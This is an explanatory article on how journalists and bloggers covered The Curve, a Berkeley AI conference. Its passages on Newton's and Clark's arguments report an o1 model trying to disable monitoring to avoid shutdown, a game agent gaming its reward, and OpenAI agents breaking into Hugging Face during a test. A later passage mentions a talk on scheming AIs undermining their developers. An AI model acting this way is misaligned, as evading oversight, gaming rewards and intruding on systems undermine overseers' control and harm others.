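# How journalists and bloggers have described The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley

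## What The Curve is and who has written about it

The Curve is an annual, invitation-only conference on the future of artificial intelligence, held over a long weekend in Berkeley, California. The Golden Gate Institute for AI, a nonprofit think tank, runs it. Guests include researchers and executives from the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, people who campaign to slow those companies down, government officials, economists, union leaders and writers. The conference has been held three times, in November 2024, October 2025 and October 2026. Nearly everyone who has written about it went as a guest, and several also spoke there, so it matters how guests are chosen and what they may repeat afterwards.

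### The three editions

Rachel Weinberg founded The Curve and ran the first edition, on 22–24 November 2024, before the institute existed. She had already helped organise Manifest, a Berkeley gathering about forecasting and prediction markets, which listed her on its team as a co-founder of the charitable funding platform Manifund. She reviewed that year's gathering in *Manifesting Manifest* (Weinberg, 2024). She planned The Curve as a smaller, more focused event. The sponsors' page, *Transformative AI discourse in >280 characters*, promised "safety, slow down, open source, and progress advocates alike". It announced 150 people, most of them personally invited, but about 220 came.

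The institute grew partly out of that weekend. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who co-founded the startup that became Google Docs, explained why in *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI* (2025), on the blog now called Second Thoughts. He could no longer make sense of what experts wrote about AI. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario, put superintelligence as little as three years away, while two researchers he thought equally qualified put human-level AI thirty years away. Even after four decades in technology, he could not say how the two projections related. The Curve had persuaded him that bringing such people together in a room would help. Newman, Weinberg and Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman founded the institute in 2025, made the conference its main annual event and took over the blog as its publication. The Packard Foundation has since given the institute $450,000 in core support.

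The institute co-hosted the second edition with Manifund on 3–5 October 2025. *The Curve 2025* (2025), the announcement on Second Thoughts, listed 250 places, but *Reflections on The Curve*, the organisers' later compilation of guests' impressions, put attendance at 350. The third edition ran on 2–4 October 2026. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Eli Pariser (2026) estimated the crowd at "a few hundred people", which suggests it was roughly the same size.

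### What the organisers want, and whom they admit

On the conference's website, Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve*, the organisers say they want to work out how to get the best outcomes from "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society on a very large scale. They want guests to debate the contested parts of that question, such as how fast AI will improve, how it will affect jobs, how dangerous it is and what it means for national security. They compare the problem to the fable of the blind men and the elephant, in which each man knows only the part he can touch.

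The format follows from this. The organisers tell guests to skip sessions if they are having a good conversation, and hand out a roster so that they can find the people they most want to meet. The programme leans towards workshops, debates and interviews, and most speakers hold an office hour after their talk. The ticket includes meals, and the venue stays open all night. These choices move the substance of the weekend into small groups, so two writers who joined different groups may give honest accounts of the same edition that have very little in common.

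The conference is invitation-only, but anyone may apply. The institute invites some people directly and chooses others from applications and recommendations. It says it looks for a mix of views, fields and "spheres of influence", but that all guests should expect AI to be transformative, be actively trying to shape it, excel at what they do and be open to learning from one another.

Of these conditions, the expectation that AI will be transformative probably has the most effect on who attends. Taken literally, it excludes people who think AI will not matter much, but it allows those who think the change will come slowly, and the list of earlier participants in Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions* supports this. The list includes Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the argument that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread gradually as earlier ones did, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist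 known for criticising the current generation of AI systems. It is hard to judge from outside how strictly the organisers apply their conditions, because the conference website has no information on how many people apply, what share get in or who makes the choice.

Ticket prices also limit who can attend. An individual ticket for 2026 cost between $450 and $1,200, depending on how early the guest booked, and an institutional ticket cost between $750 and $2,000. The institute offers discounts and, in rare cases, help with travel.

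Journalists apply in the same way as everyone else, and those who get in wear a press badge by default. The organisers say they welcome reporters whether or not those reporters plan to write about the event. On its sponsorship page, the Golden Gate Institute for AI also tells prospective backers that they will meet journalists and bloggers who are "shaping the narrative among AI insiders and the public".

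### Lighthaven

The conference takes place at Lighthaven. *What I Saw Around The Curve*, Pariser's account of the 2025 edition, describes the venue as a "quirky cluster of houses" refitted as small conference spaces. Many sessions fit into what is more or less a living room. Other writers describe the venue as a converted hotel.

Lightcone Infrastructure runs the venue and the online forum LessWrong, the main meeting place of the rationalist community. The community is a loose network of people who want to reason better, many of whom have worried for years that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Lightcone's team revived the forum in 2017 and came to believe, after interviewing its contributors, that they needed a place to meet collaborators and work through ideas in person more than a better website. After the pandemic, the team began building one, with a layout that lets people talk privately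 while staying visible to others who may want to join.

Lighthaven's other events reflect these origins. It has hosted Manifest and LessOnline, a gathering for rationalist bloggers that the Lightcone team organises itself. According to *Manifest x DC After Action Report*, it also houses Inkhaven, whose participants spend November there and must publish a blog post every day. Lightcone runs the building and the Golden Gate Institute runs The Curve, but guests who know the Bay Area will recognise the building as Lightcone's, and some critics have held the venue against the conference.

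### What guests may repeat

Part of the programme runs under the Chatham House Rule, named after the London policy institute. Participants may use the information they receive, but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of any speaker or other participant. Chatham House considers this less strict than "off the record".

The organisers use the Rule so that speakers can go beyond their public positions, and it may well achieve that, but it also makes accounts of the conference harder for readers to assess. Pariser wrote that much of the 2026 conference operated under it, and he refers to many people only by descriptions such as "one AI lab leader", who might run a company or a small team (he offered to add the name of anybody who wanted credit). When two write-ups each quote an unnamed lab employee, outsiders can't tell whether it is the same person, so agreement between accounts is weaker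 evidence than it seems. Under the same restriction, the technology journalist Casey Newton could report in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (2026) that several speakers favoured some limit on how intelligent AI systems may become, but could not name them.

This problem doesn't apply to some sessions, because the organisers record them and post the videos. Joshua Achiam, who was OpenAI's head of mission alignment when he gave an invited talk in 2025, put the recording on his own website under the title *The Challenge of the Intelligence Age*. Readers can check descriptions of that talk against the recording. But recordings contain only what people were willing to say on camera, and much of what the organisers offer is the chance to speak candidly off camera.

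### Where the writers stood

People in different positions have published accounts of The Curve, and some fit more than one description. It seems most useful to sort the accounts by what each writer was doing at the event and who published the account.

Newton is the clearest case of someone who attended as a reporter. He covered the first edition for his newsletter Platformer in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (2024) and discussed it with Kevin Roose, then of the *New York Times*, on Hard Fork, the podcast they co-hosted. Reporters can talk to people in different camps without having to defend a position on stage, and can compare what people say at the conference with what their companies say elsewhere. But some guests are presumably more careful around reporters, and reporters depend on the organisers to let them back in the next year.

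Even here, press and participants are hard to separate. The organisers have used Roose's remark that the first edition "felt like an event where history was happening" in their publicity ever since, and both men were on the published speaker list for 2026. Newton (2026) explained in *What was Hard Fork?* that they had by then left that podcast for a new one made with NPR. Newton discloses at the start of his 2026 columns that his fiancé works at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. Five people from Anthropic were on the same speaker list. Newton's tie to the company is relevant to his reporting on how sincere the labs' fears are, though it does not discredit that reporting.

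A larger group consists of people who write newsletters or blogs and attended as guests. Second Thoughts linked to several of their pieces on the 2025 edition, by Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI newsletter Transformer; Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI; Timothy B. Lee, a reporter who writes Understanding AI; Afra Wang, who wrote hers for people who aren't insiders; and Zvi Mowshowitz, whose long review *Bending The Curve* also appeared on LessWrong. Another LessWrong post, *Reflections on The Curve 2025* (2025), came from somebody who had received an email asking for help with the event. These writers follow the technical arguments closely, and other guests talk to them as colleagues, but this closeness also weakens their accounts. Lee took part in a debate on whether a superintelligent AI could take over the world, so he describes the disagreements as a participant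 with a side. Most of these writers also have an audience that overlaps heavily with the guest list. Pariser joked that you couldn't throw a rock at the conference without hitting somebody with a large Substack following.

The organisers also published some accounts themselves. Pariser, who wrote *The Filter Bubble* and co-directs the nonprofit New_ Public, let Second Thoughts republish his account of the 2025 conference, and his 2026 account appeared there as a guest post. *A Coalition For The Future*, by Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, was also a guest post there. For the compilation, the organisers asked "a few of the 350 attendees" for their impressions. They published eight replies and added most of the bold type themselves.

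The compilation is useful because it includes people who would otherwise probably never have written about an AI conference, among them the president of the American Federation of Teachers and a privacy policy director at Meta. It is weak evidence of how the event went, because the organisers chose whom to ask, they had another edition to fill, and none of the eight replies is critical of the event. Pariser's accounts deserve more weight because they are long and specific, they include things that make the labs look bad, and he warned readers in 2026 that he had seen only a small part of what happened.

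Commentators who did not attend the conference had no obligation to its hosts, but they could assess only Newton's argument, not whether he had described the weekend fairly. Most of them were responding to his 2024 column, which attacked the belief that AI "is fake and sucks", and they mentioned the conference only as somewhere he had just been. Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, sided largely with Newton's critics. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* noted that the column followed a conference with a strong AI safety focus. *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (Willison, 2024) shared a reply from Benjamin Riley, who objected to Newton's division of the field into two camps.

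Marcus answered Newton at length in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. The institute lists him as a past participant, but its list combines 2024 and 2025, so it does not show whether he attended the conference Newton wrote about. None of these texts is by an applicant the institute rejected.

| Author | Edition | Role | Place of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
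| Newton | 2024, 2026 | Reporter; listed as a speaker in 2026 | Platformer |
| Hashim | 2025 | Guest and newsletter editor; listed as a speaker in 2026 | Transformer |
| Lambert | 2025 | Guest and AI researcher | His own newsletter |
| Lee | 2025 | Guest and reporter; took part in a debate | Understanding AI |
| Wang | 2025 | Guest | Concurrent |
| Mowshowitz | 2025 | Guest | His own newsletter and LessWrong |
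| Achiam | 2025 | Invited speaker, then at OpenAI | His own website |
| Pariser | 2025, 2026 | Guest | Second Thoughts (the organisers' blog) |
| Leicht | 2025 | Guest; listed as a speaker in 2026 | Second Thoughts |
| Eight guests in the Second Thoughts compilation | 2025 | Guests whom the organisers asked to write | Second Thoughts |
| Marcus | Replied to Newton's 2024 column | Past participant, year unclear | His own newsletter |
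| Karpf, Disconnect, Riley | Replied to Newton's 2024 column | Outside commentators | Their own newsletters |

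## Press reports, from the first conference to the third

Journalists have mostly used The Curve as a starting point for articles about AI. Casey Newton drew on the first conference for an argument about AI scepticism and on the third for a policy column. The second conference became national news only because one of its speakers published his speech a week later and a White House adviser attacked it.

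### Newton's two camps

Newton spent about a tenth of his December 2024 essay in Platformer, *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, on the conference itself. He listed some of the questions the guests had come to discuss, such as whether AI threatens human existence and when governments should regulate it. His one complaint was that the event "came up a bit short" if the organisers had hoped for clashes between accelerationists and people who want AI to slow down. He wrote that it was "long on existential dread" and that he didn't think he had heard anyone argue for going faster. He still found the weekend highly useful. The sponsors' page had promised progress advocates, but one guest hears only a fraction of a programme, so Newton may have missed them.

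Newton based the rest of the essay on what he called his biggest takeaway, a gulf between two kinds of critic. "External" critics write about AI in newsletters and on social networks, and he associated them with the belief that AI "is fake and sucks". "Internal" critics, with whom he sided, build or study the systems and tend to think AI is "real and dangerous".

He reconstructed the outsiders' case as a chain of claims. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, only predict text and don't understand concepts as people do, so they can't become superintelligent. Making them larger has begun to yield smaller gains. These limits are permanent, so the industry will probably never recover its investment. He countered with ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, a planned quarter of a trillion dollars in infrastructure spending the following year, and a file of surprising applications, including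 a tool that detects tuberculosis from a patient's voice. He cited two pieces of evidence that AI is dangerous. Amazon's security chief counted 750 million attempted attacks a day, up from about 100 million six or seven months earlier. In OpenAI's tests of its o1 model, when testers led the model to believe that its actions were monitored and that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal, it tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time.

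The figures on use and spending rebut the claim that nobody wants the products, but they are much weaker evidence that language models can become superintelligent, and Newton granted that nobody knew whether they would. His better argument was about the sceptics' record. Gary Marcus had published simple problems that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not solve, and GPT-4 then solved them all. Marcus told him by email that newer models often solve the exact published examples but fail on slight variations, and that most exponential growth eventually stops. Newton has turned out to be closer to right about whether the models would keep improving, although Marcus had allowed that they might improve through something other than more data and computing power.

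The conference may have biased Newton's comparison, because he had just spent a weekend with internal critics and knew the external ones largely from their posts.

### What the replies objected to

Most of the people who answered Newton objected to how he had sorted them. Benjamin Riley, who writes about education, proposed at least nine groups of sceptics instead of two. Willison (2024), a programmer whom Riley placed among the "Technical AI Skeptics", thought the description fitted him. People in that group think it is worth understanding what AI can and can't do, and they enjoy finding its failures. They don't believe AI is fake, but they don't necessarily believe it is about to become dangerous either.

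Karpf doesn't fit Newton's scheme either, because he thinks AI is real and the hype around it is manufactured. He warmly recommended a reply by the writer Edward Ongweso, and at first saw no need to write his own.

Marcus objected on more personal grounds, calling the phrase "phony comforts" derogatory and complaining that Newton had left out his six books and his Senate testimony. He also pointed out that Satya Nadella and Sundar Pichai, who run Microsoft and Google, had recently reached conclusions similar to his own about the limits of language models. This weakens the division into insiders and outsiders, since both men are clearly insiders. When Newton stood by his framing, Marcus wrote in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out* that he was generally a fan of Newton's reporting but that Newton was missing the point, and he quoted Riley's taxonomy in support.

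The reply in Disconnect comes closest to an objection to The Curve, though none of these really is one. Its writer connected Newton's "broadside" with the weekend and complained that the industry cultivates critics of its own who obscure the root of the problem. The writer seems to be suggesting that the weekend had won Newton over, which Newton had partly conceded by presenting his essay's central idea as something he took away from the event. That is a fair reason to read the essay with some care, but it doesn't bear on whether he described the conference accurately.

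### Hard Fork and Roose's remark

Newton and Kevin Roose also discussed the weekend on an episode of Hard Fork released the same week as the essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky hosted the session Newton found most memorable, "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", which later became the title of a book. Yudkowsky has warned for more than two decades that almost any superintelligence people could build would enslave or kill them, and concludes that nobody should build one. Newton's choice fits his complaint about existential dread.

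The podcast is also the most likely source of Roose's remark that the event felt like one "where history was happening", but this is a guess. Second Thoughts quoted the remark in its announcement of the 2025 conference and credited it to "Kevin Roose, NYT" without naming an article or an episode, so he may instead have said it to the organisers. The remark is one guest's impression, though the "NYT" makes it look more like the newspaper's verdict.

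### Hashim on the gap between guests and everyone else

Shakeel Hashim devoted much more of his article to the conference than Newton had. In *We're all behind The Curve*, about 400 words at the top of Transformer's weekly digest, he wrote that leaving the 2025 conference felt like coming back from the Moon. He said the guests were asking what would happen if AI worked, while everyone else was asking whether investment in it was a bubble.

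Hashim gave the example of a discussion, led by Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, about a coming culture war over whether AI systems are persons, an economy dominated by AI agents, and who should govern space. Elsewhere, guests debated whether advances in AI would bring regime change in the United States. Hashim admitted that this sounded like science fiction and that some sceptics had come too, but he thought progress so far made many of these scenarios plausible. He was also worried that the companies that take these scenarios most seriously had responded by spending more on politics, and he found that many guests shared the worry. He told people who focus on catastrophic risks to think harder about a market crash, since it would make preparing for anything else more difficult.

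Hashim moderated the closing session, so he was describing an event he took part in. He also had little evidence for the public's side of the gap. He compared the guests with the financial news, which shows what investors were worried about that month but not much about the public. The speaker he introduced at that session described the public quite differently.

### Clark's closing speech

That speaker was Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who was a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair. When people turn on the light now, he said, they find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and some are spending a great deal of money to persuade them that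 it is only clothes.

He used "optimism" mainly to mean that he expected AI to go very far, very quickly. He had watched new abilities appear for a decade as companies used more computing power, and he saw no technical obstacle ahead. He was also hopeful that people could learn to make such systems do what they want, but he didn't think success was certain.

Clark also gave more specific reasons for his fear. Anthropic's published tests of its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, contained many more signs of "situational awareness", meaning that the model sometimes behaved as though it knew what it was. He also described a 2016 experiment at OpenAI, where he worked at the time. Researchers had trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to score without finishing the race by circling through the same high-scoring barrel, hitting walls and catching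 fire each time. Clark argued that the same problem arises when developers reward a language model for something that only correlates with being helpful. He added that AI systems had begun to write significant parts of the code used to build their successors, though he said this was not yet self-improving AI.

Clark ended with milder proposals. He wanted AI companies to spend less time persuading people of particular dangers and more time listening to unions, religious leaders and social groups. He described a relative, a schoolteacher, who had dreamed of being stuck in traffic behind a robot car that would not move. He said people generally know what is going on and should force companies like his to publish data on jobs, harm to users' mental health and misaligned systems. This is nearly the opposite of Hashim's picture, in which a few hundred well-informed people struggle to make the rest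 of the world hear them.

### The first question, and how two guests judged the answer

According to Pariser, the first audience member to speak asked Clark why he was building the company and its monsters if he was so afraid. Clark replied that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to understand the dangers, and that by disclosing them it can alert politicians and the public and bring about regulation. He acknowledged that disclosure might expose the company to lawsuits, which could soon put it at odds with its own mission. He lightly suggested some kind of liability shield for companies that report on themselves.

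The text Clark published does not include this exchange. His preamble covers a different audience question, whether his argument requires AI systems to be sentient. He answered that it does not, and that behaviour nobody can fully explain or predict frightens him whether or not the system is self-aware.

Pariser believed Clark was sincere but thought the plan was one of the wildest ideas he had ever heard. He compared it to founding Shell Oil out of concern about climate change, to compete with Exxon and be honest about the harm. His main worry was the roughly $100 billion such a plan requires, because capital on that scale "generally gets what it wants". Still, he saw merit in having an ethically driven company in the race.

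Zvi Mowshowitz was more enthusiastic. In *Bending The Curve* he called Clark's talk great and praised how he handled the questions. He contrasted it with Anthropic's usual communications, which he thought sometimes hedged too much and sometimes provoked the White House for little gain. Later, in *AI #138 Part 2*, he described the reaction at The Curve as "universally positive". That may be true of the speech, but Pariser's reaction to the business plan behind it was more mixed.

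### How the speech became a dispute with the White House

Clark gave the speech on Sunday 5 October 2025 and published it in his newsletter, Import AI, on Monday 13 October. The next day David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve a company's own interests. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported the attack for Bloomberg that day, and Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* gives the same sequence of essay and reply. Dave Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, added that Sacks had quoted the post in which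 Clark shared the essay, so he was responding to the online version, nine days after the conference ended.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" in comments to Bloomberg and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He also replied to Sacks that the rules it wanted would include a threshold to protect startups and would work best at the federal level.

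Much of the argument that followed was about whether Clark was sincere. Reed Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded for Semafor from years of listening to companies that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "aren't faking it". Pariser, who was in the room, had already come to the same view. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon, and who had no commercial reason to help Anthropic, also found their sincerity obvious.

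Sincerity doesn't refute Sacks's accusation, though, because a company can believe in a danger and also favour rules that suit it. The essay's content is better evidence, because Clark asked for disclosure rules that would bind his own company, and it is hard to see how they would give it an advantage over startups. The liability shield would have supported Sacks's accusation better, but Clark had raised it only in the discussion. Mowshowitz, who is not neutral and accused Sacks of lying, pointed out that the only state bill he could remember Anthropic endorsing outright was a California transparency law that Sacks himself had just praised. Albergotti also quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepted that Anthropic's staff were worried and thought this made the company hypocritical, since its example makes it acceptable for anyone to build AI. Clark had faced a similar question from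 the audience.

This coverage said little about The Curve itself. Ingram's *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2025) and PYMNTS's *Tensions Flare Between White House and Anthropic Over AI Regulation* (2025) mentioned that Clark had first given the text as a speech there. Albergotti discussed the essay at some length without mentioning the conference. The line about the creature was the most widely quoted, appearing in Quartz and later in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced the bedroom story in *We Turned the Light On—and the AI Looked Back* (2025) and called the essay remarkable.

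One exchange did return to the guest list. Sriram Krishnan, another of the administration's AI advisers, asked how often AI safety organisations engage with people from other schools of thought, and named Sayash Kapoor as an example. Mowshowitz answered that Kapoor had just been at The Curve, debating *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, on how far AI can speed up AI research.

### Newton on a limit to intelligence

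In October 2026 Newton reported on the conference itself, writing that the questions felt "notably more urgent" than in earlier years. He gave two reasons. OpenAI agents undergoing a test had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that July, and OpenAI and Anthropic had each described their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems research and train their own successors. Pariser, who also attended, sensed fear "bordering on panic" beneath a sunny surface.

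The most striking idea Newton heard was that society may want to limit how intelligent a future system is allowed to become. Several speakers raised it. A strict enough limit would amount to a ban on superhuman AI. He thought the speakers' apparent agreement was newsworthy in itself, and that people who voiced the idea in friendly company might soon voice it in public.

The speakers offered few details, so Newton looked for clues in what AI executives had said elsewhere. Amodei had called for a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic's responsible scaling policy sets conditions for training and releasing stronger models. Both examples come from Anthropic, where Newton's fiancé works. Other possibilities were to restrict the use of the best models for AI research, to cap the computing power a system can use or the number of copies it can run, and to stop labs from releasing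 models above a certain level. Newton noted that no single lab or country could impose such limits and that the US government opposed them. He gathered that the speakers considered all the current options inadequate, including an accord that AI leaders had signed with the president a week earlier.

The Chatham House Rule kept Newton from naming the speakers or their employers. The employers matter because a call for a cap on AI is news when it comes from an executive whose own company is racing to build the product, but not when it comes from a campaigner. Newton used executives' public remarks as clues, which may mean that some of the speakers came from the labs, but he couldn't say so. He also didn't say how many people he meant by "multiple speakers". In 2024 he had already found a crowd at The Curve in which nobody seemed to want AI to go faster, so agreement on caution among its speakers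 is weaker evidence of a change in the industry than the same agreement would be elsewhere.

He cautioned that the idea matters only if recursive self-improvement or superintelligence is possible with the current design of models. He gave that dispute one sentence, though he had spent most of an essay on it in 2024. Newton mentions "a small contingent of journalists" at the 2026 conference, but his column seems to be the only press report from it that month, so no other reporter's account supports his impression that the speakers agreed.

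## First-person accounts by writers who took part

Guests who wrote for newsletters and blogs described the weekend in far more detail than the press did, and most of them wrote about the 2025 conference. They enjoyed much the same things but disagreed about what the other attendees believed. Much of that disagreement arose because they were in different rooms.

### What it was like to attend

Pariser put the average age in 2025 in the mid-thirties and said many of the most powerful people were still in their late twenties. He found nearly everyone he talked to smart and pleasant. Helen Toner, who runs a Georgetown University centre on security and emerging technology, described for Second Thoughts kneeling by a firepit with a marshmallow skewer and holding two conversations at once. In one, a famous researcher was explaining his approach to building safe superintelligence, and in the other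 she was arguing with a younger researcher about whether bears can learn to juggle. Mowshowitz noticed that the few people in suits looked odd, and that he heard only one pitch all weekend, which was for a nonprofit.

The operations volunteer kept talks in one room running smoothly during the day and socialised at night. In the volunteer's account, the talks either told policy people what AI can do and how it could go wrong, or showed technical people how frustratingly complicated policy is. The volunteer had expected the policy people to be out of touch, because their proposals lag so far behind the technology, but found them much better informed.

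Dean Ball, who had worked in the White House science and technology office, wrote about the conference a few days later in *The Future and Its Friends* (Ball, 2025), which is mostly about institutions. He compared the way people now expand scientific research to a baker who wants to make a thousand cakes a day and buys a thousand home ovens. He thought AI would make something more like a factory possible, and that many people would fight it. At The Curve he watched Washington political types and San Francisco technologists assess each other, and he couldn't decide which side he was on. He called the guests "friends of the future" and urged them to become allies, starting with a federal law to override what he considers problematic state rules on AI.

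Leicht heard about a similar bargain in many backroom conversations. People worried about safety would get federal rules for the most advanced models, and accelerationists would get rid of the state laws they detest. Few of the people he talked to would have refused it, though many doubted the other side would keep its word.

Ball sits on the Golden Gate Institute's advisory board, as Newman mentioned when he shared the essay, so he isn't a detached observer. The institute also quotes him on the conference website as having had "five amazing conversations in the last hour".

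Mowshowitz quoted a guest who posts as Deepfates. Deepfates told people about working for a rogue AI, and they responded with polite confusion. Deepfates found it unreal that everyone was talking about the end of the world while behaving as people do at any conference.

### What guests believed about AI progress

Lambert spent the weekend debating timelines, meaning estimates of when AI will reach human-level or greater ability. In *Thoughts on The Curve*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he wrote that people now argued within the sequence of events laid out in *AI 2027*. AI systems first automate the engineers who build AI, then the researchers, and after that progress may run away. He worried that so many people took the sequence for granted and disputed only the dates. He also thought it crazy that nobody was discussing how the models work, and that everyone was "totally convinced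 that AGI is coming soon". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people across the board.)

Lambert expected AI to take over the research engineer's job, which is to implement an idea and compare it with existing methods, within three to seven years. He did not expect it to fully automate the researcher's job within five to ten. He reasoned that an AI can replace a person only if it does better than that person working with AI tools, and that much of science consists of persuading colleagues to back an idea. Over dinner, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, summarised Lambert's view as the difficulty of adding computing power cancelling out the gains from faster engineering. Lambert thought that was only part of it, because he also expects AI systems to become so complicated that each improvement is harder than the last.

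Timothy B. Lee likewise began *AI Skeptics and AI Boosters are Both Wrong*, in Understanding AI, by saying that a lot of the guests were "AGI-pilled", slang for convinced that AGI is near and will change everything. He had joined a role-playing exercise run by Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* and heard a talk by Nate Soares, who believes superintelligent AI will kill everyone. He also shared a panel with Gary Marcus, so Marcus attended the 2025 edition, whether or not he had attended the first. Lee himself thought that AI was impressive and its makers would probably profit, but that human-level intelligence wasn't close. He expected businesses to need years, and the whole economy perhaps decades, to reorganise around AI, as factories did around the electric motor.

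Mowshowitz, by contrast, found many people denying that AI would automate research or bring on a singularity. They usually did so implicitly, by discussing jobs, privacy or democracy in futures where AI had stopped improving not far beyond its current level.

Mowshowitz tried to stay out of timelines debates and noted that Lambert had made the opposite choice about how to spend the weekend, which explains most of the difference between their accounts. When someone in a group of four suggested debating timelines, Mowshowitz said no, and he walked away after the others overruled him. He agreed with Lambert that people who did debate short timelines had largely converged on automated research. But he chose to skip most of the sessions that treated AI as a normal technology, so he heard from fairly few of the people he was complaining about. He made an exception for Joshua Achiam's talk because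 of Achiam's job at OpenAI.

Lambert also inferred what people believed from what they left out, which is risky. Alexandra Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Second Thoughts that she went to get people to care about how much an AI assistant will know about them once it can read their email and calendar. That is a problem whether or not AI research automates itself a few years later, so her not mentioning automated research is little evidence of what she thinks about it. Lambert's "everyone" also can't be literally true, since Lee and Marcus were both there.

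The three-hour session between Kokotajlo and Sayash Kapoor suggests that the two camps agreed more about the near future than either Lambert or Mowshowitz implied. According to Pariser, both men thought the size of coding tasks AI can handle alone might quadruple within a year, and that revenue might reach $60–70 billion in 2026. They also agreed that use in the wider world lags far behind rapid progress in a lab. They disagreed about recursive self-improvement, which Kapoor's side considered a long way off if it ever happens. Pariser concluded that people often mistake the normal technology view for a forecast of slow progress. Mowshowitz seems to have made that mistake, at least about Kapoor, when he wrote that such discussions almost always assume AI hits a wall.

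### The same sessions, heard by different people

Writers who went to the same talk mostly agree on what the speaker said. Pariser, Lambert and Mowshowitz, for example, all reported Toner's argument in her 2025 talk that AI is "jagged", meaning it can master one task and fail at another that a person would find equally hard. According to Pariser, Toner thought this might last because some work is easier to check than other work, some depends on context that is hard to give a chatbot, some involves an adversary, and some, such as choosing a venue for an event, needs a body. Lambert agreed with Toner that the messy route to advanced AI matters as well as the endpoint. Mowshowitz thought jaggedness was mostly good news but doubted that it would give people as much extra time as they hoped.

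Mowshowitz and Pariser criticized Achiam's talk for different reasons. Mowshowitz found a lot of good thinking in it, but complained that it assumed AI would stop improving wherever further improvement would cause bigger trouble. Pariser called it especially vivid, and included it among several visions from lab employees that he found interesting but detached from politics and history. Achiam presents it as his best attempt to make sense of "a very strange next few decades".

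Mowshowitz was more critical of Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers. He was surprised to hear that teachers don't worry much about pupils cheating with ChatGPT, and he agreed with her opposition to phones in schools. But he thought she hadn't explained her claim that education is all about human interaction, and he suspected she was mainly protecting teachers' jobs. Weingarten told Second Thoughts that after the talk she heard dozens of concrete ideas on student privacy and AI safety that her union hadn't considered.

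The accounts differ most on a debate between Lee and Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. Mowshowitz missed it because it clashed with another session. He regretted this, as he expected the debate to be extremely funny and one-sided, and he clearly expected Shlegeris to win. Pariser, who watched it, thought Lee "patiently and compellingly poked holes" in the idea that intelligence alone would let a superintelligence take over the world. Lee argued that the world is too chaotic for even a very intelligent system to steer reliably, and that other AI systems, perhaps slightly less intelligent but still vigilant, would be trying to stop it.

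Pariser's account is better evidence of how the debate went because he was there. But he is one listener, he already found predictions of a smooth path to superintelligence too deterministic, and he doesn't report any of Shlegeris's replies. Lee didn't mention the debate in his article.

The two writers also describe the debate's subject differently. Mowshowitz said it was about whether keeping AI agents under control will be hard. Lee's vigilant AIs are a weaker answer to that question, because somebody has to keep them under control too, and they offer little protection if they can scheme with the system they are supposed to be watching. Mowshowitz did hear Shlegeris speak at another session, on AI systems that work against their developers from inside, and thought that even Shlegeris was too hopeful. Mowshowitz thinks people who give important work to scheming AIs smarter than they are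 will lose.

### The pin board

The organisers put up boards on which guests could mark their opinions with pins. One board asked where AI belongs on a "technological Richter scale", which rates how much a technology changes the world. As Mowshowitz explained it, the internet, cars and electricity are an 8, fire and agriculture are a 9, and the rise of the human species is a 10. He counted dozens of pins. Most were at about 10, a handful were at 9, a few were off the top of the scale, and one was in the high 8s. He took this to mean that only one guest thought AI would be merely as big as the internet.

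The person who had set up the board replied in a comment that the pin putting AI at 8 was one of three starters, at 8, 9 and 10, meant to show guests that they could add their own. That pin and one of the pins at 9 represented no one's opinion. The person had wrongly guessed that some guests would choose lower numbers.

The correction makes the result more lopsided, but it also shows why the board is not a reliable poll. Lee compared AI with the electric motor and the personal computer, which sounds like an 8. He was at the conference, but there was no genuine pin at 8, so he either chose a much higher number than his article suggests or, as seems more likely, didn't use the board. Kapoor's published view also sounds closer to an 8 than a 10. There were dozens of pins for about 350 guests, so many guests may not have taken part, and those who did could see where earlier guests had put their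 pins.

The organisers had also told applicants that they should expect AI to be transformative, so very low answers were unlikely. The board is decent evidence that dozens of guests thought AI would matter at least as much as agriculture. It doesn't show what share of the conference agreed, and since the scale has no dates, it isn't evidence for or against Lambert's claim that everyone expected AGI *soon*.

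Other boards have similar limits. On one, people were asked whether they worried more about misuse of AI or about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Nearly everyone who answered said both.

### How the mood changed

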